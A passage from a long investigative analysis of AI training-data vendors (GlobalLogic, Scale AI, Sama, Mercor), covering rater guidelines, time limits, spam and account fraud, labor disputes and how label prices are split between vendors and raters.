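There is no report of whether Google pays GlobalLogic by the task, which would reward GlobalLogic for rushing, or by the hour. If it pays by the hour, the pressure to hurry more likely comes from a target that Google set. It would be unfair to blame GlobalLogic alone for the timers without seeing the contract.

### The rule against skipping

Until December 2024, GlobalLogic's raters could skip a prompt if they lacked the expertise to judge it. A new guideline then read, "You should not skip prompts that require specialized domain knowledge". Raters were to judge the parts they understood and add a note that they lacked domain knowledge. According to Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers*, they could still skip a prompt only if a large part of the material was missing or if the content was harmful and required a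 special consent form.

This rule came from Google. GlobalLogic announced it to the raters as a change from its customer, according to Techzine's *Google’s Gemini terms force contractors to review AI responses*. GlobalLogic may have been free to send cardiology questions to people with medical training, but Google required raters without that training to answer them too.

Labels can be more accurate when raters skip tasks they can't judge. Suppose one rater in ten can judge cardiology answers and picks the better one 90% of the time, while the other nine can only guess. If those nine skip, 90% of the labels are right, compared with 54% if nobody skips. One rater wrote in internal correspondence that skipping was surely meant to pass the task to "someone better".

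Google may have had good reasons for the change. Skipped tasks hold up a batch, and a rater under time pressure can claim ignorance to avoid a long task. People without expertise can also judge whether an answer is readable. The rule does little harm if Google excludes the accuracy scores of raters who noted that they knew nothing about the subject. But if nobody reads those notes, guesses can't be told apart from expert verdicts in the data. It is unclear from the leaked guideline and Google's statements how Google uses the notes.

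### A medical answer in three minutes

The 2023 instructions included an example about finding the right dose of lisinopril, a drug for high blood pressure. In an invented exchange, a user with high blood pressure who takes ibuprofen every day for back pain asks for the usual dose of lisinopril. Answer A has headings, gives a correct dose, links to a hospital's website and recommends seeing a doctor. A doctor would immediately prefer Answer B, a single plain paragraph that gives the same dose and warns that daily ibuprofen can weaken the drug's effect and damage the kidneys.

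A rater without medical training has three minutes to judge answers that total 300 words. Reading them takes about 75 seconds, which leaves 105 seconds for scoring and a comment, with probably enough time for one search. Raters were instructed to look for misleading content "based on your current knowledge or quick web search", and did not have to do a rigorous fact check to judge helpfulness.

The dose is the obvious thing to look up, because it is a number and the user asked for it. Both answers give the correct dose, so checking it doesn't help the rater choose between them. The rater can still compare length, layout, spelling and tone, and can see that A has a link, though not whether the linked page supports the answer. Most of these cues favor A. A rater who happened to search for the two drugs together would find the warning within seconds and choose B, so the label depends largely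 on which claim the rater checks.

In another example from the instructions, an answer about Michael Jackson gives the wrong year for a film. The mistake is reasonably classified as minor in that context. But raters can't reliably apply the same standard to a medical answer, because they lack the expertise to know which mistakes are minor.

With fifteen minutes, the rater would have time for several searches and be much more likely to find the problem. Under GlobalLogic's old rule, the rater could have skipped the task. According to the press reports, the three-minute limit applied at Appen and Accenture in 2023 and the no-skip rule at GlobalLogic more than a year later, so perhaps no rater ever worked under both.

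### The 97% target and the limits on questions

According to Fraizer, GlobalLogic's 97% accuracy requirement applies to its content moderators, who flag violent, sexual or hateful material. It is unclear whether Google or GlobalLogic chose the figure. Suppose a reviewer checks 100 of a moderator's decisions and allows three disagreements. A moderator who agrees with the reviewer 97% of the time on average will fail about a third of these checks by chance, and one who sincerely disagrees on 10% of cases will almost never pass. The target therefore gives moderators a strong reason to guess the reviewer's opinion.

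The rules can be hard to apply. In April 2025 GlobalLogic sent raters new guidelines that allow a model to repeat a user's slur but not to introduce one. Raters could reasonably disagree about whether a model that builds a new insult around the user's slur is repeating it. Google said its hate speech policy had not changed. Because the guidelines came from GlobalLogic, raters could not tell whether they were reading Google's policy or GlobalLogic's version of it.

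Moderators would normally ask a colleague about such a case, but they are no longer allowed to ask each other "too many questions". Fraizer describes this limit as one of the restrictions GlobalLogic placed on staff after the union began organizing, which suggests that the vendor set it.

Some limits on discussion between raters are good practice. If raters compare notes before judging an answer, one person's mistake can spread to the rest, and several matching verdicts may reflect only one person's opinion. This justifies stopping raters from discussing an answer before they have judged it, but not from asking what a guideline means.

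GlobalLogic settles disagreements in a way that lets raters influence each other's scores, which independent judging is supposed to prevent. In the investigation that the sociologist Antonio Casilli reprints, a rater describes "consensus meetings" between people who had scored the same answers differently. The rater said that in practice the more domineering of the two bullied the other into changing their scores. Casilli told the Guardian that people with more motivation or cultural capital tend to sway such groups. Agreement figures calculated after these meetings would be high, but they would be a poor measure of how often the raters had agreed on their own.

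### Why closer contact carries a legal risk

Raters told Alba in 2023 that Google had never communicated with them directly about the new AI work. They could reach the company only through a comment field on each task. US employment law gives developers one reason to avoid direct contact with raters.

The law can treat two companies as joint employers of the same workers, in which case each must bargain with the workers' union and may be liable for violations of the workers' rights. In February 2026 the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), the federal agency that handles these disputes, withdrew its 2023 standard and formally reinstated the 2020 one, as Redmond (2026) reports for the US Chamber of Commerce. Under the 2020 standard, a company is a joint employer if it has substantial direct and immediate control over essential terms of the work, such as hiring, supervision, wages and benefits.

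Staff at Accenture Flex, an Accenture subsidiary, voted 26–2 to join the Alphabet Workers Union in 2023. The next year, a divided National Labor Relations Board (NLRB) ruled that Google was their joint employer, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google Jointly Employs Contract Workers, US Labor Board Rules* (2024). The ruling does not cover GlobalLogic's raters, because the Accenture Flex staff were mostly writers, designers and quality specialists who produced content for Google. On April 8, 2026, the board ordered Google to bargain with the Accenture Flex staff in *Accenture d/b/a Accenture Flex and Google, LLC, as joint employers* (2026).

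In that case, Google argued that it had stopped maintaining wage and benefit standards for Accenture Flex in July 2024. The board refused to reopen the question, partly because Google had not raised the change before the board's ruling that November. Requiring a vendor to pay decently gives a union evidence of the developer's control, so developers have a legal incentive to drop the requirement.

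This effect has limits. A customer's involvement does not automatically make it an employer. On April 30, 2026, the NLRB (2026) reversed a regional official's finding that the hospital group PeaceHealth was a joint employer of another firm's doctors. A developer could probably re-judge a sample of delivered labels at little legal risk, because that checks a product, but training individual raters or answering their questions every day looks more like supervision. Developers also have reasons unrelated to unions for using vendors, so the law may only reinforce a distance they would have kept anyway.

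A customer can also end its contract with the vendor. Google let its contract with Cognizant, which supplied staff for YouTube Music, run out in 2024 after those workers had unionized. A federal appeals court then threw out the National Labor Relations Board's order to bargain and its finding that Google was a joint employer, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google Dodges Joint Employer Bargaining Order Via Court Test* (2025). The court found that the case was moot because the contract had ended.

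Google is also challenging the Accenture order. The human resources association SHRM quotes Google as saying that it "does not control the employment terms or conditions" of these workers. In April 2026 a random draw sent the case to the Ninth Circuit federal appeals court, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google’s Challenge to Joint Employer Ruling Heads to Ninth Cir* (2026). That court will decide whether Google is a joint employer.

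### The dismissals of 2025

On January 21, 2025, Levario and other union members sent coworkers a survey about pay and conditions through GlobalLogic's internal social channels. Two weeks later the company banned using those channels during working hours. Levario complained to Hitachi, and GlobalLogic fired him within hours of replying to the complaint. It later fired Michael Bailey, who had shared a recording of a disciplinary meeting in a private union chat, and a third worker who had warned colleagues that taking on management duties could affect their right to join the union.

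GlobalLogic cut hundreds of jobs in the first months of 2025, and Outlook Business reports that more than 200 raters lost their jobs in a later two-month period. Workers say the company was replacing experienced raters with cheaper ones. The layoffs could also reflect lower demand from Google. The reports do not include the hiring records needed to distinguish the two explanations.

Either way, experienced raters left. When an Accenture team that worked for Google lost most of its jobs in 2023, a trainer on the team predicted in Fortune (2023) that quality would suffer "irrevocable damage" because overseas replacements would have to rush through training. The trainer was in a dispute with both companies, and no published measurement has tested the prediction.

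The firings may also affect what Google learns about its data. In Motta's model of supervision, the principal gains from hearing directly from the agent, not through the supervisor. Google's raters had little more than a comment field for reaching the company directly, and after three dismissals they had good reason to be careful about complaining anywhere.

The union filed a charge with the NLRB on February 18, 2025, alleging unlawful rules and retaliation. The NLRB's docket page, *GlobalLogic and Hitachi, Joint Employers* (2025), names Hitachi as the joint employer and does not list Google as a party. That case was open in December 2025, with no ruling listed. The union filed a second charge, over a firing, on May 30, 2025, and the NLRB still listed it as open in April 2026. An individual filed a third charge against GlobalLogic in December 2025, and it was open in November 2026 (NLRB,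 *Global Logic Inc*, 2025).

For part of 2025 the board had too few members to decide cases. It now has enough, but its new Republican majority may reconsider several precedents, according to OnLabor's *Stanford RAs Withdraw Their Union Petition Amid Threat to Columbia*.

### What Google says

Google responds to complaints about conditions by saying that the vendor is the employer. It told Eidelson that the raters "are employees of Hitachi, not Alphabet" (Google's parent company), and that it audits suppliers for compliance with its code of conduct. This is a reasonable answer to complaints about the firings, and perhaps about pay, but not about the no-skip rule, which Google wrote. The Ninth Circuit has to decide in the Accenture case whether it is a complete answer in law.

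Google also says that ratings "do not directly impact" its algorithms or models and are, in aggregate, one measure of how well its systems work. Nobody outside the company can confirm this. If it is true, a careless rating never becomes a training signal, which would remove much of the concern. But the claim doesn't rule out indirect effects, since a measure of quality can influence which version of a model Google releases or which fault its engineers fix next.

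The statement also covers only ratings. Levario rewrote answers and drafted detailed instructions for training Google's products, according to Fraizer, and Accenture staff wrote creative responses for Bard.

Averaging many ratings removes random mistakes but not the ones raters share. If each of five non-specialists has a 70% chance of preferring the polished answer about lisinopril, the majority will prefer it 84% of the time.

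Google's third reply is that raters judge style and format as well as content. It told Engadget that the no-skip rule need not affect accuracy, because raters score only the parts they understand. That is a good answer for tasks about layout, and some raters who worried about accuracy may have been working on tone, as Google suggested in 2023. But GlobalLogic's raters also had to score whether answers were true and cited accurate sources. One super rater was told to check the accuracy of questions on astrophysics and mathematics, despite having "no knowledge" of either.

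Google also pointed to FACTS Grounding, a benchmark it had released that week, which tests whether a model's answer is accurate according to the text it was given and detailed enough to be useful. The benchmark can detect a claim that contradicts the text, but it would miss answer A's failure to mention ibuprofen unless the text mentioned the danger.

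## Google and Scale AI: paid spam and the vendor's own filters

GlobalLogic's raters complained that they had too little time for careful work. At Scale AI, another of Google's suppliers, people collected expert pay without doing the work, according to leaked documents and former contractors. In June 2025 the business magazine Inc. reported on Bulba Experts, a program in which Scale's raters produced training data for Google's AI systems between March 2023 and April 2024. Landymore summarizes Inc.'s findings and Scale's denial in *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into*. Google and Scale stopped working together after Meta bought 49% of Scale in 2025.

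### How Scale found its experts

Scale reaches raters through two of its own platforms, Remotasks and Outlier. On Remotasks, the older one, gig workers did jobs such as drawing boxes around objects in images and rating chatbot answers. Outlier recruits for work that needs more knowledge. AFP reported that Outlier listed work for experts in biology, the Malay language and coding in Spanish at $30 to $50 an hour. Outlier has more than 900,000 freelancers, according to *AI training platform Outlier illegally surveils European platform workers*, a statement by noyb, a privacy group that has filed complaints against Scale.

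Sign-up is largely automatic. According to AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers*, applicants give a name, address and phone number, confirm the number through a link, and provide identity and tax details. An account counts as "ready to task" once Outlier has verified it. Labeling firms such as Remotasks then use qualification exams, training and performance monitoring, according to *The Secret Life of Data Labelers*. The Guardian's *Porn, dog poo and social media snaps* reports that some Outlier raters also had to sit repeated, unpaid interviews with an AI to qualify for assignments.

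These steps can show that an identity document is real and that somebody passed a test, but not that the applicant has a doctorate in chemistry or that the person who passed the test will do the work. Customers sometimes required degrees for Bulba projects, but a former Remotasks queue manager, who reviewed and approved raters' work, told Inc. that nobody verified the degrees. A former rater said Scale "just hired everybody who could breathe".

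The queue manager also complained that many of the raters weren't native English speakers. That is weak evidence of bad work, since many competent chemists aren't native English speakers. The missing degree checks matter more, because Google was supposed to be getting expert judgment and couldn't tell from a label whether an expert had produced it.

### What counted as spam, and why Scale paid for it

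In the documents, Scale's staff described spam as "writing gibberish, writing incorrect information, GPT-generated thought processes". The last item refers to raters using a chatbot to write the reasoning they were supposed to supply themselves.

A reviewer can spot gibberish in seconds. Incorrect information takes longer because someone has to look it up, and even then the reviewer can't easily tell a spammer from an honest rater who made a mistake. Chatbot-written reasoning is even harder to catch because it reads well, follows the instructions and is often correct. It is still a problem for Google, which pays experts for reasoning that a chatbot might not produce.

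Many spammers got paid because Scale didn't have enough people to catch them, according to Inc.'s sources. Some who were caught came back through a VPN, which hides a user's real location. Memos and guidelines called for rejecting or removing raters from particular countries, including Egypt, Pakistan, Kenya and Venezuela. Supervisors were also advised to run submissions through ZeroGPT, a tool meant to detect text written by ChatGPT.

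The country bans probably removed a lot of spam, but they also barred every honest rater in Kenya and did little to stop anyone who could disguise their location. It seems the company could no longer judge submissions individually.

Scale also made the opposite mistake, if its workers in the Philippines are right. In The Washington Post's *Scale AI’s Remotasks workers in the Philippines cry foul over low pay*, raters said that supervisors withheld payments for inaccurate or late work, and sometimes gave no reason. One expected $50 for three days' work and got $12. Another lost access to the platform, along with more than $150 in earnings. Scale AI's *Scale and Remotasks*, by contrast, mentions round-the-clock support and an anonymous hotline, and reports that nearly 75% of more than 5,000 workers surveyed rated their satisfaction at 4 or 5 out of 5. A survey of current workers would miss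 people whom Scale had already removed.

When a vendor relies on a crude check under heavy load, one would expect it to pay some spammers and refuse to pay some honest raters. Both errors hurt quality, because careful raters earn less than they should and careless ones earn more.

### When volume outruns checking

The same queue manager recalled that Scale's Allocations team, which assigned raters to projects, once "dumped 800 spammers" into the manager's team, where they spammed "all of the tasks". The number is one person's recollection, but some arithmetic shows why even roughly that many spammers would overwhelm a review team.

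If each of the 800 submits 20 items a day, Scale has 16,000 items to review daily. A reviewer who spends five minutes on each item gets through 96 in an eight-hour day, so Scale would need about 167 full-time reviewers for these people alone. With fewer reviewers, it must delay delivery, check only a sample or spend less time on each item.

Spammers also submit a disproportionate share of the work because they finish tasks faster. In a hypothetical example, an honest rater needs 30 minutes for a task and a spammer needs three, so the spammer submits ten times as much in the same hours. If one rater in ten is a spammer, 53% of the submissions are spam. A vendor that recruits mostly honest people can therefore still receive more spam than real work, unless it limits how much each person can submit before someone has checked their first few items.

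Such a limit would slow a project at the start, when a large customer is most impatient. Recruiting more people raises output on the first day, but the problems caused by bad recruits show up later, in the review queue or in the customer's model.

### What a reviewer gains by approving

Landymore gives no figures for what Scale's reviewers earned. A vendor that pays reviewers by the item, as many vendors pay raters, gives them a reason to approve the work they check.

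Say a reviewer earns $1 per item, and one item in five is spam. Skimming and approving takes two minutes, so a reviewer who approves everything earns $30 an hour. Reading properly takes five minutes, and a rejection takes another three because the reviewer has to explain it. The careful reviewer averages 5.6 minutes per item and earns $10.71 an hour.

The vendor could re-check some of the approvals and deduct $10 for each piece of spam it finds. The hasty reviewer approves six pieces of spam an hour, so skimming still pays better until the vendor re-checks about 32% of approvals. Re-checking that many is expensive, and the second reviewer must also be paid, which raises the same problem again.

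Hourly pay removes the direct reward for approving items, but a quota of items per hour restores most of it. Rejecting an item is also more likely than approving it to start an argument with the rater.

### "Before anything goes to customers"

A Scale spokesperson told Inc. that the story contained many inaccuracies, and that the documents showed "clear safeguards in place to detect and remove spam before anything goes to customers". The claim about safeguards may well be true but incomplete. The memos and the use of ZeroGPT show that Scale was looking for spam and trying to remove it.

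The reply is also compatible with the payments. If Scale paid raters when they submitted their work and filtered it afterwards, the spammers were paid for work that Google never saw. If Scale paid only for work that had passed its checks, those checks had missed the spam it paid for. Neither the spokesperson's statement nor the former contractors' accounts establish whether Scale paid before or after filtering.

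Scale has mixed incentives. It loses money on spam that it pays for and then removes, so it has good reason to keep spammers out. But once work has been submitted, Scale has to replace each item it removes before it can invoice, so a stricter filter raises its costs. With a laxer filter, Google pays for more spam.

A filter also changes the mix of submissions that get through. In this invented example, a vendor receives 1,000 submissions and its filter never rejects careful work.

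| Submission | Received | Removed | Delivered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful work | 700 | 0 | 700 |
| Gibberish | 100 | 99 | 1 |
| Incorrect information | 100 | 60 | 40 |
| Chatbot-written reasoning | 100 | 30 | 70 |

Of the 811 items delivered, 111 (14%) are still spam, although the vendor can truthfully report that it removed 189 pieces of spam and a customer who browses the delivery will find almost no gibberish. Chatbot-written work makes up 63% of the delivered spam, up from a third of the spam the vendor received. Fluent, low-effort work is the most likely to get through, and the customer is least likely to notice it.

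Google can learn very little about how well Scale's filter works from the number of items it removes. Google would need the miss rate, which is the share of spam that gets through. It could estimate this by re-judging a random sample of what it receives or by planting known spam among the submissions, much as vendors plant golden questions. Without such tests, Google depends on a filter it can't inspect, so Scale's assurance is what the economic models call soft information.

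Landymore's summary doesn't say what share of Bulba submissions were spam, how much of the spam reached Google, or how much Google used in training. Landymore suggests that the spam might explain some of the failings of Google's AI Overviews, but offers no evidence for this, and those failings could have many other causes. The documents are good evidence that Scale received spam, but only a reason to suspect that it passed spam on to Google.

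Scale was also careless with the project instructions. TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files* summarizes a Business Insider investigation of 85 documents, totaling thousands of pages, that Scale kept as public Google Docs. Anyone with a link could open them and, in some cases, edit them. They included at least seven confidential instruction manuals for Google projects. This exposed customers' secrets, and a manual that explains what a good submission looks like is also useful to someone who wants to fake one. It is unknown whether any spammer used them this way.

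### Raters who ask a chatbot

Chatbot-written work continued after Bulba. For *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, Cox (2026) spoke to three contractors on OpenAI projects and obtained internal documents, one of which mentions projects with more than ten thousand contractors. Two of the three said people had lost their jobs for using AI. One said it happens "all the time" and that, in a group of thousands, "there are tons that have been caught".

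Reviewers on that work have very different instructions from Scale's. They may not use GPTZero, a popular AI detector, or any similar tool, because such tools "are not reliable". Instead, they look for repeated words, AI-style punctuation and suspiciously fast work, and are supposed to judge the overall pattern. They also must not tell raters why they suspect AI, since that would make AI use easier to hide.

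False positives help explain the distrust of detectors. Suppose a detector flags 80% of chatbot-written text and 10% of human text, and one submission in ten comes from a chatbot. Among 1,000 submissions, it correctly flags 80 and wrongly flags 90, so more than half of the flagged submissions are human-written, and 20 chatbot-written ones still pass. These error rates are invented, and real detectors vary. Human reviewers also make mistakes, but nobody has published their error rates. Contractors post suspicious examples in Slack channels and ask colleagues whether they are AI, and one contractor said that "Usually the answer is yes". But people post only what already looks suspicious, so this doesn't show how common chatbot use is or how often the colleagues are right.

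Cox reports dismissals but no measured rate, and a count of people caught would leave out those who hid it well. The best-known measurement comes from 2023, when Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West asked a few dozen workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk to summarize medical abstracts. They estimated in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* that 33% to 46% had used a language model, based on keystroke records and a detector built for the task. In a follow-up on another summarizing task, Veselovsky and colleagues put the share at about 30%. It fell by about half when they asked workers not to use chatbots and made chatbots harder to use, for example by blocking copy and paste.

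Those experiments involved summaries on open platforms and models that are now years out of date. The rate among today's preference raters could be much higher or much lower. The follow-up at least makes it plausible that a ban reduces chatbot use without ending it. Two of Cox's contractors worked for Mercor, whose contracts forbid the use of language models. Mercor says it removes anyone it confirms used AI to complete a task.

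All of these clues except speed depend on written text. A rater who uses a chatbot to choose between two answers submits only a click, and can avoid seeming too fast by waiting a few minutes. That is one reason to ask for written justifications, as NVIDIA did, though a chatbot can write those too.

Random clicking is just as hard to detect. A fourth contractor, who had worked on models for several AI companies, told Cox that they sometimes chose answers at random and sometimes picked the worst one on purpose. The contractor doubted that this made much difference, because hundreds of other people were also rating.

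### Accounts for sale

A vendor's records of who judged what are useful only if the person doing the work is the person who signed up. Business Insider's *AI training is booming* found at least 100 Facebook groups offering real or fake rater accounts for sale, about 40 of which have since been removed for policy violations. Internal records also showed Scale fighting such fraud and restricting users from some countries.

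The trade in accounts exists because Outlier pays by location. *The Secret Life of Data Labelers* puts pay for labeling at from $1 an hour in Kenya to $25 or more in the United States. A worker in Nairobi who uses a Canadian's account and keeps half the pay can earn many times the local rate. To get past location checks, these workers use residential proxies, which route their traffic through an ordinary home connection in the account holder's country and are harder to detect than a VPN.

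AlgorithmWatch's reporters posed as a resident of Spain and let a man with a Kenyan phone number start opening an Outlier account in their name. They stopped when the system asked for photo ID. The man said he got ten false accounts a day ready for work. The reporters then tried to buy an account that supposedly earned $35 an hour. The seller asked for $70, then another $30, then another $50. They paid the first two amounts but never received the account.

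Some of this market is therefore fraud against would-be buyers, and the number of advertisements overstates the number of working accounts. The reporters found better evidence of real sharing when they then posed as a Romanian account holder and offered 40% of the account's earnings to anyone who would do the work. Six people in Kenya got in touch. One showed a Canadian account he had used the week before and said its owner gave him 50%. Another had images of projects he had done through an Italian account.

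These workers may be good at the job. One said he specialized in mathematical problem-solving, and another said that poor work gets accounts suspended, so hired workers have some reason to be careful. But the developer is misinformed about who did the work. A label attributed to a Canadian chemist may come from someone who never took the chemistry test. A developer that wants the preferences of Italians may get those of Kenyans and be unable to tell from the data.

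Account sharing can also mean that verdicts on the same pair of answers, which are supposed to be independent, come from one person. One man told the reporters that Outlier had blocked 40 of his accounts, though he said he ran a team, so many people may have been using them. If one person worked 40 of the 200 accounts on a project, and the vendor sent each pair to three accounts at random, about 10% of pairs would get at least two verdicts from that person. With 2,000 accounts on the project, only about 0.1% would, so the danger is mainly in small, specialized projects, which are the ones that need experts.

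The threat of dismissal is also weaker when raters can buy a new identity. Suppose skipping the work saves a rater $10 of effort per task. If dismissal costs the rater $1,000 in future earnings, the vendor can deter skipping by catching one careless task in a hundred, but it has to catch one in ten if the rater can return under a new identity for $100.

Outlier would not say directly whether it can be sure the people who sign up are the ones who do the tasks. It said that every contributor must pass identity verification, that it uses "real-time behavioral signals and fraud detection", and that it investigates flagged accounts promptly. An American student who rates for Outlier in Germany had noticed the company banning far more people.

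Tighter checks on raters also raise privacy concerns. In October 2026 noyb filed five complaints in four European countries over Outlier's biometric identity checks and its tracking of raters. *The people training AI say they're being surveilled* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that Scale rejected the allegations, saying that it discloses its practices and that contributors agree to them, and that no regulator had found wrongdoing by early November. Raters also told The Guardian that Hubstaff, a program that can take screenshots of the websites they visit, monitored them constantly. A source at Scale said the program's purpose was to pay people accurately. Screenshots could catch a rater who uses a chatbot on the monitored computer, but not one who uses it on a phone.

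### Experts for show

In *The Meta-Scale AI Partnership*, Casilli alleges that Scale recruited highly educated people as "window dressing" for investors and left them idle for months while others did the work for minimal wages. This is a more serious accusation than poor screening because, if it is true, Scale would have known that it was misdescribing its raters.

The evidence for this is thin. Casilli relies partly on the leaked Bulba documents, which support the claim about mass hiring without proper checks. The claim about idle experts comes from Arends and Cleary's investigation for the news outlet Africa Uncensored, which examined Mindrift, a platform owned by a different company, Toloka. According to the Pulitzer Center, which supported their work, they analyzed thousands of Mindrift's job postings and concluded that it hired en masse despite having limited work, to look big enough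 for contracts with large technology companies. Job postings can show that a firm recruits more people than it needs, but not who does the labeling.

Vendors also have an ordinary reason to keep experts waiting. Tech Policy Press' *How AI Hype Masks the Exploitation of African Workers* calls the practice "labor hedging" and quotes a Mindrift blog post that explains it openly. If a customer suddenly asks for 50 cybersecurity experts, Mindrift wants to have found and vetted them already, and the customer may then get exactly the people it asked for.

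The Guardian's reporting is more relevant because it concerns Outlier. Raters there described transcribing pornographic soundtracks and labeling photos of dead animals, and Scale faces accusations that it advertises high pay and then offers much less. The source at Scale said that rates change only when raters opt in to different, lower-paid projects. Giving experts menial work wastes their time and may deceive them. Showing that Scale also deceived its customers would require comparing the credentials it promised for a project with those of the people who did the tasks, and only Scale is known to hold both records.

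## Sama and Mercor: how the price is divided between vendor and rater

Vendors seldom disclose how much of the customer's payment reaches the raters, but leaked documents give figures for Sama and Mercor. Sama, once called Samasource, employed people in Kenya to label text for OpenAI in 2021 and 2022. Mercor sells the work of lawyers, doctors and screenwriters to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, among others. Sama's raters took home between a tenth and a sixth of the price, while Mercor's receive about two-thirds, though the two shares don't measure quite the same thing.

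### Sama's $12.50 an hour

The figures for Sama come from *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour* (Perrigo, 2023), a TIME article based on payslips, hundreds of pages of internal documents and interviews with four employees. In late 2021 OpenAI signed three contracts with Sama, worth about $200,000 in total (about $150,000 according to OpenAI), for labeling descriptions of sexual abuse, hate speech and violence. Around three dozen people did the work.

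OpenAI used these labels to train a filter that detects toxic text, so raters sorted passages into categories instead of choosing between answers, as they would for preference data. Categories have definitions, which makes a label easier to check than a preference, but some passages were still hard to classify. One rater asked OpenAI's researchers whether a story counted as sexual violence if it began with a rape and the victim's consent later became ambiguous, and the documents contain no reply.

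OpenAI paid Sama $12.50 for each hour of work.

| Take-home pay | Per hour | Share of the price |
|---|---|---|
| Junior rater, minimum | $1.32 | 11% |
| Junior rater who exceeded every target | $1.44 | 12% |
| Quality analyst who met every target | $2.00 | 16% |
| Lowest pay according to Sama | $1.46 | 12% |
| Highest pay according to Sama | $3.74 | 30% |

Sama would not say which jobs paid close to $3.74. Junior raters, who made up most of the teams, received a basic salary of about $170 a month, a supplement of roughly $70 because the material was so explicit, and commission for accuracy and speed. Exceeding every target added only 12 cents an hour, or about a dollar a shift, which is a weak incentive to be accurate, especially as part of it rewarded speed.

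Part of the rest of the $12.50 went to Sama's other costs. Sama told Perrigo that the price covered "all costs", including infrastructure, benefits, and the analysts and team leaders who worked only on this project. The company told Quartz, in a statement quoted by BigDATAwire, that it paid $210 to $323 a month, more than double Kenya's minimum wage, and provided meals and counseling. But Kenya has no universal minimum wage, and the minimum for a receptionist in Nairobi was $1.52 an hour, more than a junior rater's lowest take-home pay.

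Even if every hour of a junior rater's work needed a full hour of supervision at Sama's top rate, take-home pay for both workers would total $5.18, or 41% of the price. The other 59% would have to cover taxes, benefits, offices, counselors and any profit. Outsiders can't tell how large any profit was without Sama's accounts.

### Seventy passages or 250

Three employees said Sama expected them to label 150 to 250 passages in a nine-hour shift, but Sama said the figure was 70. Passages ran from about 100 words to well over 1,000.

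Suppose the average passage had 500 words and a rater read 240 words a minute and took no breaks. Each passage would take just over two minutes to read. At 70 passages a shift, the rater would have more than five and a half minutes left to decide on each label. At 150 passages, the rater would have about a minute and a half, and at 250, about five seconds. The quality of the labels therefore depends heavily on the true quota, which the published evidence doesn't establish.

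OpenAI said that it set no productivity targets, but because it paid by the hour, it had the most to gain from speed. Each passage cost OpenAI $1.61 at 70 passages a shift and 45 cents at 250, while Sama received $12.50 an hour either way. Sama might still have pushed for speed to win more work, or because the contracts also specified a number of passages.

In February 2022, Sama canceled all its work for OpenAI, eight months before the contracts were due to expire. The cancellation followed a pilot project in which Sama collected violent and sexual images, some of them illegal. Sama said OpenAI had added the illegal categories after work began, and OpenAI said there had been a miscommunication. Most of the raters moved to other projects without the $70 bonus, and some lost their jobs.

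### Mercor's revenue and margin

Mercor's raters are contractors who work from home on their own computers and pay their own taxes. Their share of the price is therefore bound to look larger than the share a Sama employee in Kenya takes home, even if both vendors were equally profitable.

The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show* is the original report on Mercor's finances. Mercor took in $614 million during the first half of 2026, 70% more than in all of 2025. About 91% of the $614 million came from developers of foundation models, the large general models behind chatbots.

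Mercor pays about two-thirds of its revenue to contractors, according to 茄子's Chinese summary of the report. The right-hand column below is calculated from the margins in that summary.

| Period | Gross margin | Direct costs per $100 of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 27% | $73 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 33% | $67 |
| 2027, Mercor's projection | 46% | $54 |
| 2030, Mercor's projection | 56% | $44 |

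Mercor's 2026 margin and the two-thirds paid to raters add up to the whole price, so raters' pay seems to make up nearly all of Mercor's direct costs. If that remains true, the raters' share of every $100 will fall from $67 in 2026 to $54 in 2027, a drop of about a fifth, and by 2030 it will be about a third below its 2026 level.

Raters can receive more money in total even if their share falls. Two-thirds of $614 million is about $410 million in six months, or $2.3 million a day, which fits Bloomberg's figure, repeated by Moneywise, of more than $2 million a day. Sacra estimates that Mercor's annualized gross revenue rose from $2 billion in June 2026 to $3 billion at the end of October. If raters received two-thirds of the first figure and 54% of the second, their total annual pay would rise from about $1.3 billion to $1.6 billion. The effect on each rater's income depends on how many people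 share the work and how many hours they put in.

In November 2026 Mercor raised $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion, double its October 2025 valuation. Nieva (2026) reported in *Empresa de etiquetado de datos con IA, Mercor, busca recaudar 500 mdd* (Forbes México) that Mercor had been seeking $500 million in July. The new investors include NVIDIA, which had bought preference data from Scale AI.

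Mercor's chief executive announced the round in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (Foody, 2026), which describes a network of more than five million experts who are "getting paid" to train models. The payments for the first half of 2026 would come to about $80 each if spread over five million people, so most of the network must have done little or no work. The same payments average roughly $525 a week for each of the 30,000 or so people who work in a given week.

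Foody also says that Mercor spends three times as much on inference (running AI models) as on employee salaries. The ratio shows how heavily Mercor relies on models, possibly for tasks such as interviewing applicants or checking work. It doesn't show that models have replaced raters, because "employees" presumably means Mercor's own staff and not its raters, who are contractors.

### How $67 could become $54

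Several changes could raise Mercor's margin from 33% to 46%, and they would affect the labels very differently. This table shows how large each change would have to be on its own. The reviewers' share of pay and the 80% margin are invented.

| Change | Size needed | Likely effect on labels |
|---|---|---|
| Lower pay | Hourly rates fall by 19% | Raters with better options leave |
| Faster work | Each task takes 19% less paid time | Raters check fewer facts and lean more on length and layout |
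| Fewer human checks | Mercor drops all its reviewers, if they now receive a fifth of raters' pay | More mistakes reach the developer |
| Automated review | The same saving, plus enough to pay for the models | Models catch slips in format but miss errors they would make themselves |
| Different products | 28% of revenue comes from a product with an 80% margin | None on the existing work |
| Higher prices | Customers pay 24% more for the same work | None |

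In July 2026 Mercor announced the purchase of Deeptune, a startup that builds copies of business software in which AI agents can practice. Mercor can sell access to each copy repeatedly without paying a rater each time. It also advertises "off-the-shelf data", which it can sell to several customers after paying for it once. A higher margin in 2027 could therefore come partly from these products, and would not by itself be evidence of worse labels.

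But the margin had already risen from 27% to 33% before the Deeptune deal, and pay on at least one large project had fallen. In 2025 Mercor had about 5,000 people tagging Instagram videos for Meta at $21 an hour, according to one of them, an illustrator who spoke to Josh Dzieza for a 2026 feature in The Verge. In November Mercor ended the project, citing "scope changes", and invited the raters to a new one called Nova. They found it was the same job at $16 an hour.

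If Mercor was earning its average 2025 margin of 27% on this job, Meta was paying about $28.80 an hour. If that price stayed the same, the pay cut would have raised Mercor's margin on the job to 44%. Meta may instead have negotiated a lower price and kept some or all of the saving.

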